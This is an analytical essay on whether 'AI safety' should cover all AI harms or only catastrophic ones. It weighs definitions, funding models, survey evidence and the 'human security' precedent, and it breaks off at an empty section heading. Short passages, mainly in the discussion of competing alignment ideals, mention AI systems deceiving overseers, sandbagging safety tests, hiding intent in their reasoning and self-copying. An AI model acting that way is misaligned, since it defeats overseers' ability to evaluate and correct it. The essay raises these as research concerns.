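# Should "AI Safety" Mean Every Harm from AI or Only Catastrophe? The Strategic Case for Broad and Narrow Definitions

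## What do people mean by "AI safety", and what does the choice of meaning decide?

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. People in the field disagree about which harms it covers. A broad definition, often called the "big tent", covers work to prevent any harm from AI, from a bank's biased loan decisions to human extinction. A narrow definition covers only, or mainly, work to reduce catastrophic risk (the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths or the loss of human control over AI systems) and existential risk (the chance of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). The choice of definition has practical consequences because governments have named institutes after the term, companies publish safety frameworks, and grantmakers fund safety research.

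The two sides argued the point in public in March 2024, after a committee of executives and academics that advises the White House held a panel on what "AI safety" should include. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article on the news site Semafor, collected their views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, wanted one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for the project of making banks' AI systems lend fairly, because it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. He also said that most people who work on AI bias had scorned extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening every word for anti-extinction work in order to kill that work. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit long focused on existential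 risk, said that people who are worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. If everyone followed that advice, there would be little need for an umbrella term, whether broad or narrow.

Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the broad sense came first and that academic researchers, then companies' trust-and-safety teams, had always defined the problem broadly. The UK's AI Safety Institute, announced in autumn 2023, then tried to limit the term to technical issues with future advanced systems. US policy kept the broad sense. In a speech that same weekend, the Vice President included young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers under AI safety.

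Albergotti favored a narrow definition. He compared AI safety to the work of the US workplace-safety regulator, which protects workers from physical harm and would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off staff and cut carbon emissions. He also reported a worry that "AI safety" would become a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI". The exchange mixes a question of strategy with a question of history, which need separate answers.

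### Three conceptions of the field

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) calls the broad definition the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Even this excludes research that does not chiefly aim to reduce harm, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed, or how AI could help people flourish.

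Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception defines it by method, as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify a system's hazards, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. Work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies those methods to AI.

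People do not always use the definition they profess. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, yet treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to the field. Similarly, Wikipedia's article on AI safety defines the field broadly, by accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. A survey that asked researchers for a definition would probably make the field look broader than it is in practice.

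The table below shows what each of the three conceptions implies for research on five cases. The engineering column also relies on Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), which defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI.

| Research on | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased loan model | Inside | Outside | Inside if it uses hazard and risk analysis, but engineers have not traditionally counted unfairness as a safety harm |
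| A chatbot that encourages self-harm | Inside | Outside | Inside: bodily injury and severe psychological harm |
| A self-driving car crash | Inside | Outside | Inside: a standard case |
| Help with a bioweapon | Inside | Inside | Doubtful: engineers treat malicious harm as security |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Inside | Inside | Split: experiments on flawed objectives count, philosophical arguments do not |

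The Safety Conception covers every case, so anyone who adopts it needs another way to rank them. The two restrictive conceptions cover nearly opposite cases. A car crash is clearly a safety problem to an engineer, but it falls outside the Catastrophic Conception. Help with a bioweapon is central to the Catastrophic Conception, but Habli explains that engineers treat unintended harm as a safety incident and malicious harm as a security event. A call to "narrow" AI safety is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which restrictive conception to adopt.

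Some researchers narrow the term in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky. *Astra* (2026), a taxonomy of AI risks in India's digital public goods (shared software for uses such as schooling and lending), lists 37 classes of risk but leaves out existential and catastrophic risks as still speculative in India's current deployments. Policymakers differ too. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* compares the AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the largest models, and concludes that a model could be safe under SB 1047 and still fall short of the AI Bill of Rights.

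### Concept creep, and who diluted whom

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone with less power. The concept then widened vertically to include milder behaviour, such as unrepeated or unintended acts, and horizontally to include new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning, and new settings, such as adult workplaces and the internet.

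Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that since people began to apply "safety" to AI, its meaning has crept vertically, to less severe harms, and horizontally, to new kinds of harm. They take their baseline from safety science, the discipline behind international standards for electronic safety systems, cars and other machinery. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health means chiefly death, bodily injury and severe psychological damage. Measured against this baseline, concern about a chatbot user's low mood or emotional dependence is vertical creep, and concern about biased hiring software, the erosion of democracy or existential risk is horizontal creep.

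That last classification reverses the usual complaint, since the people who most often object to a diluted "AI safety" are those who worry about extinction. It is also the easiest one to dispute. Death comes first on the engineers' own list of harms, and extinction looks like the worst possible entry on that list, whereas vertical creep extends a term to milder harms. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk covers more than deaths, because it includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value and meaning. This answer works well for the scenario in which humans survive but lose control of their future, but less well for extinction itself.

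They attribute the widening mostly to changes in technology. Older systems followed fixed rules inside known boundaries and could do only certain kinds of damage, whereas a chatbot adapts to its user, holds open-ended conversations and reaches people in every sector at once. They do not say whether the widening is progress.

Engineers have not settled on a response. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) defends the older meaning. It argues that AI developers have confused safety with alignment, the effort to make systems follow human goals and values, and so treat a system as safe when it does what its makers intended. A system can do what its makers intended and still be dangerous, which is why engineers write safety requirements separately from functional ones. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a review for an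 engineering-safety charity, broadens the engineering meaning to include the working conditions of the people who label training data and the habitats destroyed by mining for computer hardware.

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger, an AI researcher who was a founding research director at the UK institute, recalls that "AI safety" came into use around 2015 among people concerned with existential risk. He thinks they were trying to make their subject respectable by widening it to include things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he gives the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example. The attempt partly succeeded, but it diluted the term, and "AI existential safety" caught on as a remedy. When Krueger arrived at the UK institute, the other research director, Yarin Gal, identified as an AI safety researcher but not as an "AI existential safety" researcher.

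Outside evidence supports part of this account, that the remedial term was in use by 2020. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) describes a podcast in which Andrew Critch, who had just written a paper with Krueger on "human existential safety", separated that idea from safety in general. But the evidence for the motive behind the 2015 change is one participant's reading of his own community.

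Who diluted whose meaning of "safety" therefore depends on where the history starts. If it starts with safety engineering, researchers on bias and researchers on extinction both arrived late and stretched an established word. If it starts with the small community that Krueger describes, that community's own members stretched the term first and can hardly blame bias researchers for all of the stretching. If it starts with Nelson's academics and trust-and-safety teams, the British government narrowed the term. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they are histories of different things: the word "safety", the phrase "AI safety", and the practice of studying harm from algorithms.

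The evidence about the phrase itself leans against Nelson. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase, even though they favour the broad definition. Albergotti reports that, until recently, people who worked on bias and surveillance saw themselves as belonging to separate fields. But the choice between the two meanings should depend on which does more good now, not on which came first.

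### Term, coalition and demands

Arguments about the "big tent" often go wrong because the phrase does not distinguish between how much the term "AI safety" covers, who belongs to the coalition, and how much the coalition demands. Any one of these can be broad while the others are narrow.

A broad term does not by itself produce a broad coalition. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who wrote with whom. They labelled papers and authors by keywords, kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The links between the camps were also fragile, since about 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of them. By Albergotti's account, "AI safety" was growing into an umbrella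 term during these years. However, roughly half of the authors in the sample had matched keywords from both lists, so the camps shared topics much more than they shared co-authors.

People can also act together without agreeing on what "AI safety" means. Roytburg and Miller point out that the 2023 call for a moratorium on AI research drew support from both communities. Supporters of that single demand did not first have to decide whether a biased loan decision is a safety problem.

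The number of demands a movement makes and how detailed they are both affect who can join. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that popular movements cannot keep revising specific requests, and that AI policy requires constant revision. A movement built a few years ago around a pause at the level of GPT-4 (an OpenAI model of 2023), or around a fixed threshold of computing power, would have an unworkable programme today. Leicht contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which did very well with one simple aim. Other people are concerned about AI but share no common demand. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, residents protesting against a data centre and researchers writing reports on the singularity, with little cohesion among them. Very cautious demands also limit support.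 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a request for chief executives to commit to pausing if everyone else does will rally only so many people.

Once these are separated, several positions that sound opposed are compatible. People could adopt Yudkowsky's two names, and those working under each name could still support the same bill. Using Nelson's broad term does not commit anyone to a broad programme. The argument that AI safety needs more allies is about the coalition, and someone making it would still have to show that a broader term would attract those allies.

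### What a definition can change

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say of their own proposal that a concept affects the amount of harm only through the decisions people make with it, mainly about which research to favour and which experts to listen to. The boundaries of a field shape what its members read, whom they work with and how they judge one another's papers. Fearnley and Habli add that these boundaries also affect how funders allocate money and what kinds of regulation governments pursue.

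The choice of definition most plainly affects hiring and funding. A company has a reason to keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams if it adopts the Catastrophic Conception, but not if it adopts the Safety Conception. If two groups applying for grants ran similar experiments on a present-day model, only the group that tied its results to future systems would have done safety research under the Catastrophic Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this as gatekeeping, since the people who make that connection are mostly those who already accept the narrow definition. A funder who cares about catastrophe might answer that the grants are meant to fund work that makes this connection.

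The definition of AI safety also determines when a company must act. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one triggers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control. Only NVIDIA's and Cohere's contain a trigger for discrimination. Under the others, a model that systematically disadvantaged Black applicants for housing would not set off any safeguard. Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks also influence which tests get built, and that those tests influence which research can win funding and publication.

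Even the size of the field depends on the definition. Silva had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and deliberately gave them the narrow definition of safety that frontier developers use. On that definition, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics, which had 1,213 that year. Over the whole period, there were 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller used a looser definition and found nearly equal numbers, with 2,874 papers on safety and 2,959 on ethics. They also used a different list of conferences and different methods, so the definition accounts for only part of the gap.

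Of the 2,182 safety papers in the narrow count, only 28 dealt mainly with control of untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biorisk. Almost three-quarters concerned interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), attacks on models to find weaknesses, and training methods for alignment. Silva concludes that the field barely studies the catastrophes it invokes. That conclusion is too strong, because many researchers work on interpretability and alignment in order to prevent loss of control, and the count leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports. But the count does show that a paper can be labelled "safety", even in the narrow sense, without being about any particular catastrophe.

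The meaning of "AI safety" affects what counts as progress. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) distinguishes three uses of the term among people who build test data: whether a model produces or detects hateful and dangerous content, whether users can trick it into producing what it should refuse, and whether it commits fraud or leaks private data when using software tools. A good Kiswahili test for one of these doesn't cover the other two. A reader who concluded from it that somebody had checked Kiswahili "safety" would be wrong, though every statement in the test's documentation might be true.

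Supporters of each definition make claims about cause and effect, which evidence from experiments, budgets, publication records and the history of other fields can help assess. Critics of the broad definition say it takes effort away from the gravest risks and draws political attack. They also say it lets companies present product safety (work to stop current products from harming or offending people) as a reduction in catastrophic risk, and leads policymakers to overestimate how much danger has been removed. Defenders of the broad definition expect it to bring allies, money and academic standing. If it does bring money, it matters who receives it. A movement might also be able to keep a wide coalition together under a narrow definition, without having to choose between allies and precision.

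## Does a broad definition take effort away from the gravest risks?

Money and researchers' time are limited, so a field that covers every harm from AI might spend less on the worst ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this fear is mistaken. They argue that a broad field would neglect catastrophe only if work on catastrophe did less good than other work, and in that case it would be right to neglect it.

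### The case for judging every project on its merits

They use conceptual engineering, a method in which philosophers ask what a concept ought to mean, given what people need it for. They want the concept of AI safety to explain why the field's typical research programmes belong together and to help reduce the harms that AI systems cause.

The broad definition explains why people who do very different work belong to one field. Some AI safety researchers ask whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, while others write software that detects abnormal inputs to a model, but both groups aim to prevent harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception, which ties the field to catastrophic harms from future systems, explains less because it would arbitrarily leave out much technical safety research. Most of that research consists of experiments on existing models, and its main questions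 (how to make models resist attack, how to train them on human preferences, and how to interpret what happens inside them) concern small harms as much as large ones.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that small and large harms are often continuous. A language model's hate speech and its bomb-making instructions both come from the text on which developers trained it. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of harms that social researchers already study. Damage to democratic processes, for example, could on a larger scale cause lasting political disempowerment.

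For the practical purpose, they compare three imagined research communities. The unrestricted community ranks projects by how much they are expected to reduce harm from AI, and governments consult its experts according to how much those experts know about reducing it. The catastrophe community follows the same rules but counts only catastrophic harm from future systems. The engineering community counts every harm but accepts only methods that an engineer would recognise.

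They conclude that the unrestricted community would reduce harm the most. The catastrophe community would pass over good projects on present harms and leave out the people who understand those harms. It would also lose what people with wider social expertise might have contributed to work on catastrophe itself. The engineering community would neglect theoretical work on autonomous AI agents, which have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. They also suspect that a catastrophe-only field would let companies talk about safety while resisting regulation. Critics of the broad definition make the same charge against it.

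They reply that research on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority in the unrestricted community. It would still come first if it reduced harm more than other work did. Otherwise it should not come first, because a community that put it first anyway would be less safe. They openly say they expect it to reduce harm less than other work.

Much of this conclusion follows from how the three communities are described. Someone who picks the best projects from a full list cannot do worse than someone who picks from part of it, as long as both can tell which projects are best. But a definition only determines what is on the list. A funder could accept that AI safety is all research aimed at reducing harm from AI and still rank projects by citations, press coverage or what companies will pay for. The three imagined communities rank projects perfectly within their limits, but real funders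 make mistakes. A broad definition could take effort away from preventing catastrophe if those mistakes mostly affected one kind of work.

### What reviewers can see

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. They use this point against the narrow definition, since a catastrophe-only field can justify an experiment on a present model only by assuming that the lesson will carry over to future ones. But the same point undermines the assumption of fair ranking, because it gives a reason to expect lopsided mistakes. A reviewer can check whether a new filter lowers the rate of racist output, but has to guess at the value of a project meant to keep some future system under control. Even if that project succeeds, nobody will be able to count the disasters it prevented.

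An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a funder has ten units of money. Each unit spent on present harms prevents 2 units of harm, and reviewers can see all of that benefit. Each unit spent on preventing catastrophe prevents 3 units of harm, but reviewers can see only 1 of those 3. If reviewers rank projects by the benefit they can see, all the money goes to present harms and prevents 20 units of harm. Reserving half the money for catastrophe would prevent 25 units (5 × 2 + 5 × 3).

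If each catastrophe project really prevents only 1 unit of harm, as the reviewers judged, ranking by visible merit still prevents 20 units. The reserve prevents 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 15 units, a quarter less. The table adds two cases in which reviewers judge catastrophe work to be worth 3 units.

| True benefit per unit spent on catastrophe | Benefit that reviewers see | Harm prevented by ranking on visible merit | Harm prevented by an equal split |
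|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 25 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 |

Ranking on merit beats the equal split when reviewers judge risks accurately, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini would predict. The split does better if reviewers judge badly, whether they underrate catastrophe or overrate it. Some critics believe that, in practice, reviewers overrate it. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how public debate handles risk, cites a 2023 Washington Post piece that described extinction from AI as purely hypothetical and quoted people who compared the case for that risk to religion. If those critics are right, work on present harms, rather than on catastrophe, needs a protected share of the budget.

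If the true benefit of catastrophe work is *c*, the equal split prevents 10 + 5*c* units of harm, while spending everything on present harms prevents 20. The equal split is therefore better whenever *c* is above 2. Reviewers who see only a fraction *v* of that benefit will wrongly spend everything on present harms when *c* is above 2 but *v* × *c* is below 2. If *c* is 3, they will make this mistake whenever they see less than two-thirds of the benefit.

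A funder who does not know *c* has to use its expected value, which an unlikely but large value of *c* can dominate. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that *c* is 20, and otherwise it is 1. The expected value is 2.9, so the split prevents 24.5 units on average, which is more than 20, even though it is the wrong choice nine times in ten. Arguments for work on existential risk often have this form. Sceptics have good reason to distrust it, because a long run of disappointing results would look the same whether or not the funder's judgement was sound.

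The example leaves out the fact that returns usually fall as a funder works down a list of projects, which favours a mixture even when reviewers judge every project correctly. It also leaves out relabelling. Researchers can present the same experiment as a contribution to the safety of present systems or of future ones, and a reserve gives them a reason to choose the label that gets funded. If half of the reserved money went to present-harm projects that had only changed their description, the total in the original case would fall from 25 to 22.5. That is still more than 20, so relabelling weakens the case for a reserve but does not defeat it.

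People who favor a reserve and people who favor open competition therefore disagree about how large the catastrophic risk is, how much research can reduce it, and how well reviewers can judge that research. Defining "AI safety" doesn't settle any of these questions. A funder could adopt the broad definition and still reserve part of the budget for research on catastrophic risk, much as a medical research council can reserve money for rare diseases. The narrow definition is a cruder way to protect that research. Any money given to "AI safety" then goes to it by default, and nobody has to defend the reserve every year. People who think reviewers will always underrate catastrophic risk may prefer the narrow definition for that reason.

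### When one kind of work sets back another

So far, the two kinds of project have competed only for money. They might also undo each other's results. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that this happens with work that goes under the name of "alignment". Their paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), distinguishes three ideals:

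- Task Reliability: the system does what people want it to do.
- Social Judiciousness: the system's outputs, in the setting where people use it, do not create or worsen undesirable social trends.
- Takeover Avoidance: the system does not optimise for undesirable effects in the real world, such as escaping human control.

Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to confidently state falsehoods. People concerned about misinformation want less of it, because users may believe and repeat what a model tells them. But someone who worries about takeover may object that a model that makes fewer errors is more competent, and that competence is what makes an AI system with bad goals dangerous. For instance, a better grasp of its own situation might help such a system deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform on a safety test. On this view, reducing hallucination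 is good only if it comes with specific countermeasures.

Their other cases follow a similar pattern. Developers might train a model so that its written reasoning never offends users or looks suspicious. Users would see a better product, but the training could leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to hide its intent. Developers might also try to reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. A model needs better access to the truth to push back on a user's pseudoscientific theory, and this may also make it more aware of its own situation. A company whose models can override users' convictions also gains a kind of power that some people fear in itself.

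These examples limit the continuity argument without refuting it. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects, such as filtering training data and having outside parties test models, serve several ideals at once. The comparison between hate speech and bomb-making instructions fits this pattern, since a developer can reduce both by removing dangerous text from the training data. Continuity seems most plausible for harms that come from what a model has learned to say. It is less plausible for harms that would come from the goals a capable system pursues, because the small harms of that kind often happen when a system lacks competence, while the large ones require it.

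Jha and colleagues do not estimate how often such conflicts arise. They list as an open research question how often reducing hallucination measurably increases abilities relevant to scheming. They answer the objection that the ideals rarely conflict in practice by saying that they have found no positive argument for it in the published literature, but that answer applies equally to the claim that conflicts are common. Their paper establishes that the ideals can conflict, but until someone measures the rate, it shows little about how much effort the conflicts waste.

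They also conclude that no single ideal can unify conflicting aims, just as nothing can be red all over and green all over. But the aim of reducing harm overall could unify them. A drug that helps the heart may damage the kidneys, and doctors weigh both effects within one profession that has one purpose. A broad AI safety field could similarly weigh fewer false statements against a greater risk of deception. Two separate fields might each fund work that the other considers harmful and have no reason to notice the conflict.

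Jha and colleagues disagree most directly with Harding and Kirk-Giannini about institutions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social harms and research on catastrophe to appear at the same conferences. Jha and colleagues want conferences to distinguish areas of alignment in their submission tracks and choose reviewers for each area, and they consider Roytburg and Miller's proposals for unifying the two literatures premature. In the ten-unit example, specialist reviewers might see more of the benefit of work in their own area, which would reduce the error that makes a reserve attractive. But specialists cannot decide how much money each area should get. Whoever compares the areas would still understand catastrophic risks as poorly as before.

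They give one case in which a vague word could misdirect effort directly. The EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent and requires appropriate tools for evaluating models, but its discussion of audits does not separate the ideals. As a result, even a competent audit could fail to address an official's concern. An official worried about discrimination could end up with an audit of whether a model can copy itself to other computers, and one worried about takeover could end up with an audit for demographic bias.

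### One agency and one declaration

Albergotti's comparison with an imaginary version of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, is about capacity. He doubts that any one agency, organisation or profession could attend to every effect of AI, even if someone could rank every project correctly. He thinks the people who guard against bioweapons or accidental nuclear war probably should not also be the people who make image generators reflect ethnic diversity. He also had in mind the newly created US AI Safety Institute, whose mandate ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

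This is a persuasive argument about staffing, because an office with fifty employees and a list of twenty harms will have two or three people on each, and expertise in bioweapons does not transfer to hiring software. It is a weaker argument about what "AI safety" should mean. OSHA deals with workplace safety while other US agencies deal with the safety of cars, aircraft and consumer products, and nobody takes the shared word to mean that one agency must do everything. Governments could divide the work on AI in the same way and name each part by putting an adjective before "safety".

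The comparison with OSHA also supports restricting AI safety by kind of harm, whereas most critics of a broad definition want to restrict it by severity. OSHA covers a narrow range of harms, but they vary widely in severity, from falls off ladders and hearing damage to explosions at chemical plants. An AI safety institute on the same model would handle car crashes, chatbots that encourage self-harm and perhaps explosions at automated factories. This is close to the baseline that Fearnley and Habli take from safety science. Loss of control would fit awkwardly, because a takeover that killed people would count as a safety failure, but one that left them alive and powerless might not.

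Another form of the objection is that if "safety" covers everything, the word no longer focuses attention on anything. Fearnley and Habli note that widening harm-related concepts can reveal overlooked suffering but can also trivialise severe cases. One test case is the declaration that governments signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which warned of serious and even catastrophic harm and also called for attention to human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy (Fortune, 2023). The philosopher John Tasioulas remarked that the signatories had stretched "safety" to include "pretty much all values under the sun" (University of Oxford, *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, 2023).

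Tasioulas partly welcomed the stretch, though people sometimes read his remark as a plain complaint. He hoped it was a tacit admission that the earlier focus on existential risk had been too restrictive, and possibly misleading. He also wondered whether the organisers had been looking for a politically neutral notion that different factions could gather under. On the same page, his colleague Brent Mittelstadt made the opposite criticism, that the summit had defined safety narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and so had ignored a decade of research on the harms of existing systems.

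Both descriptions can be accurate, because Tasioulas was reading the declaration and Mittelstadt was looking at the agenda. The declaration listed many values, but the summit concentrated on frontier AI, and the UK's new AI Safety Institute, according to Nelson, worked only on technical issues with advanced systems. In this case, a broad definition of safety did not take effort away from the gravest risks. However, the declaration required little of its signatories, and Tasioulas thought its value might be largely symbolic. A broad definition in a grant programme's terms of reference would have more influence on where money goes.

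### Does attention to one risk reduce attention to another?

People on both sides complain about distraction. Lulu Shi, another contributor to the University of Oxford page, called the focus on human extinction dangerous because it draws attention away from harms such as surveillance, which already affect marginalised groups. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a similar editorial in the journal Nature, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks now. The opposite worry is that a broad definition draws attention away from the gravest risks, but both worries assume that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide.

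Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that assumption in three online survey experiments with preregistered hypotheses. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

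Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes and, in the later rounds, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

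The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The only sign of distraction appeared in May, when participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was just short of significance after correction. The same participants rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely, the opposite of what distraction would produce, but that difference was not significant after correction either. Hoes and Gilardi measured both outcomes again in June with a larger American sample and found no significant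 effect on either. This time, the estimated effect on impact ratings was an increase of 0.11 points.

This is fairly good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim. A few alarming headlines about extinction do not make people stop worrying about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the result, goes further and recommends presuming, in general, that claims of distraction are false.

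The experiments are less helpful for judging how a broad definition affects work on catastrophe, because they measured public attention rather than funders' decisions. A participant can raise every rating on a questionnaire at once, but a funder with a fixed budget who gives more to one programme must give less to another. Concern about one risk could therefore support concern about another while the programmes still competed for the same grant, unless the added concern also enlarged the budget.

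The published analysis also estimates only how existential headlines affect concern about immediate harms. Someone worried about a broad definition needs to know whether constant talk of biased lending and misinformation lowers concern about extinction. One group read only about immediate risks, and Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so another researcher could test this. Even then, the effect of reading five headlines for a few minutes would be weak evidence about the effect of spending years in a field where most colleagues work on something else.

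Participants' ratings may matter more than the effects. In the June survey, participants thought AI was considerably less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to cause it. They rated the two about equal in impact, which is surprising because one of them is human extinction. If a broad field set its priorities by public concern, catastrophe would probably come second even if no one had been distracted from it.

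### The precedent of "human security"

Specialists in international politics had a similar argument over the word "security". In 1994 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) proposed "human security", the idea that security policy should protect people and not only borders. It covered economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security (Krause, 2007, *Towards a Practical Human Security Agenda*). The UNDP had strategic reasons for this breadth. It wanted to influence a 1995 world summit on social development, and it hoped that governments would move money from their armies to more productive uses now that the Cold War was over.

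The term spread quickly. Canada, Norway, Japan and Switzerland built foreign policy around it, and dozens of charities and research institutes adopted it. From 1999, the foreign ministers of a loose network of states met every year to pursue a common agenda.

Paris (2001), in *Human Security*, called the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". He complained that it gave policymakers little guidance in choosing between competing goals. He suggested keeping it as the label for a broad category of research within security studies, which is roughly how the Safety Conception would use "AI safety". According to the website E-International Relations, Paris also called the term a "rallying cry" that had united diverse states, agencies and campaigning groups, and he credited their coalition with significant achievements, including the convention against anti-personnel landmines. The vagueness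 that made the term a poor guide to policy also helped to hold the coalition together, because a term that ranked the members' causes would have placed some of them last.

Krause wanted to keep the term useful by narrowing it. He distinguished "freedom from want", the UNDP's broad version, from "freedom from fear", which covers only violence and the threat of violence. He wrote that the broad version is a shopping list of problems with no necessary link between them. When every threat to well-being counts as a security threat, the term becomes a loose synonym for "bad" and no longer helps anyone set priorities.

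He added that a broad label can attract the wrong kind of effort. Governments tend to respond to security threats with exclusion, soldiers and emergency powers. He doubted that these were suitable responses to HIV/AIDS or migration, which had both come to be treated as security problems. Something similar could happen with AI. Secrecy and restricted access make sense for a model that can help to design a pathogen, but publicity and open data might work better against unfair lending.

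The landmine treaty is the favourite example of those who prefer the narrow definition of human security. Krause lists the campaign for it among the policies of "freedom from fear", along with controls on small arms and support for the International Criminal Court. Petrova's *Humanitarian Arms Control I* describes the 1997 treaty as focused on human security because it requires states to clear mines and assist victims. Black (2014) reports that many observers regarded civil-society coalitions as indispensable to the treaty and to the founding of the court.

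However, the treaty is better evidence for narrow demands than for a narrow definition. States concluded it three years after the UNDP launched the broad version and two years before the network of foreign ministers began its annual meetings. The campaigners asked governments to give up one weapon, and anyone could join them without deciding whether hunger or illiteracy is a security problem.

Defenders of the broad version answered that critics were judging it by only one of its functions. In *The Idea of Human Security*, Gasper (2008) explained how such a contested concept had kept and redirected so much attention by pointing to several of them. It gave people a shared language and a new focus for investigation, guided evaluation and policy design, and motivated action. Even Krause conceded that it had given coherence to policies that previously looked unrelated. The broad version also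 had one large priority, to spend less on armies and more on development.

That reply is fair, but such a general priority leaves most of the choices open. A Japanese-backed trust fund for human security paid for food projects for farmers in East Timor, health projects in Tajikistan and the rebuilding of schools in Kosovo. All of these sound worthwhile, and the concept of human security would not help someone decide which one to cut. They would need some other method, such as comparing costs and benefits. A research funder who adopts the Safety Conception is in the same position, so much depends on the quality of the ranking that goes with it.

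The broad definition did not bring lasting agreement either. At the UN's 2005 World Summit, eleven years after the launch of human security, governments endorsed freedom from both fear and want but committed themselves only to "discussing and defining" the idea. The Barcelona research centre CIDOB (2025) finds that human security shaped EU foreign policy through the 2000s and 2010s but has since suffered a backlash. An essay on E-International Relations attributes the apparent decline partly to conceptual ambiguity and partly to the misuse and failure of interventions carried out in the idea's name, though it also notes a revival of interest. Because the decline has several causes, it cannot be blamed on the broad definition alone.

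The precedent may also support broad definitions less than it appears to. Mines had been killing and maiming civilians for decades before states banned them, so even a loosely defined movement could see why they deserved priority. Loss of control over an AI system has no comparable casualty record, and a broad field that waited for one before prioritizing the problem would act too late.

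## Does a broad term bring allies?

The vague label "human security" helped unite states, charities and campaigners who wanted different things. Supporters of a broad definition of "AI safety" hope it can do the same for people who worry about jobs, children, discrimination or extinction. Sociologists have studied this strategy in older movements, and several large coalitions on AI have formed since 2025.

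### How movements add issues

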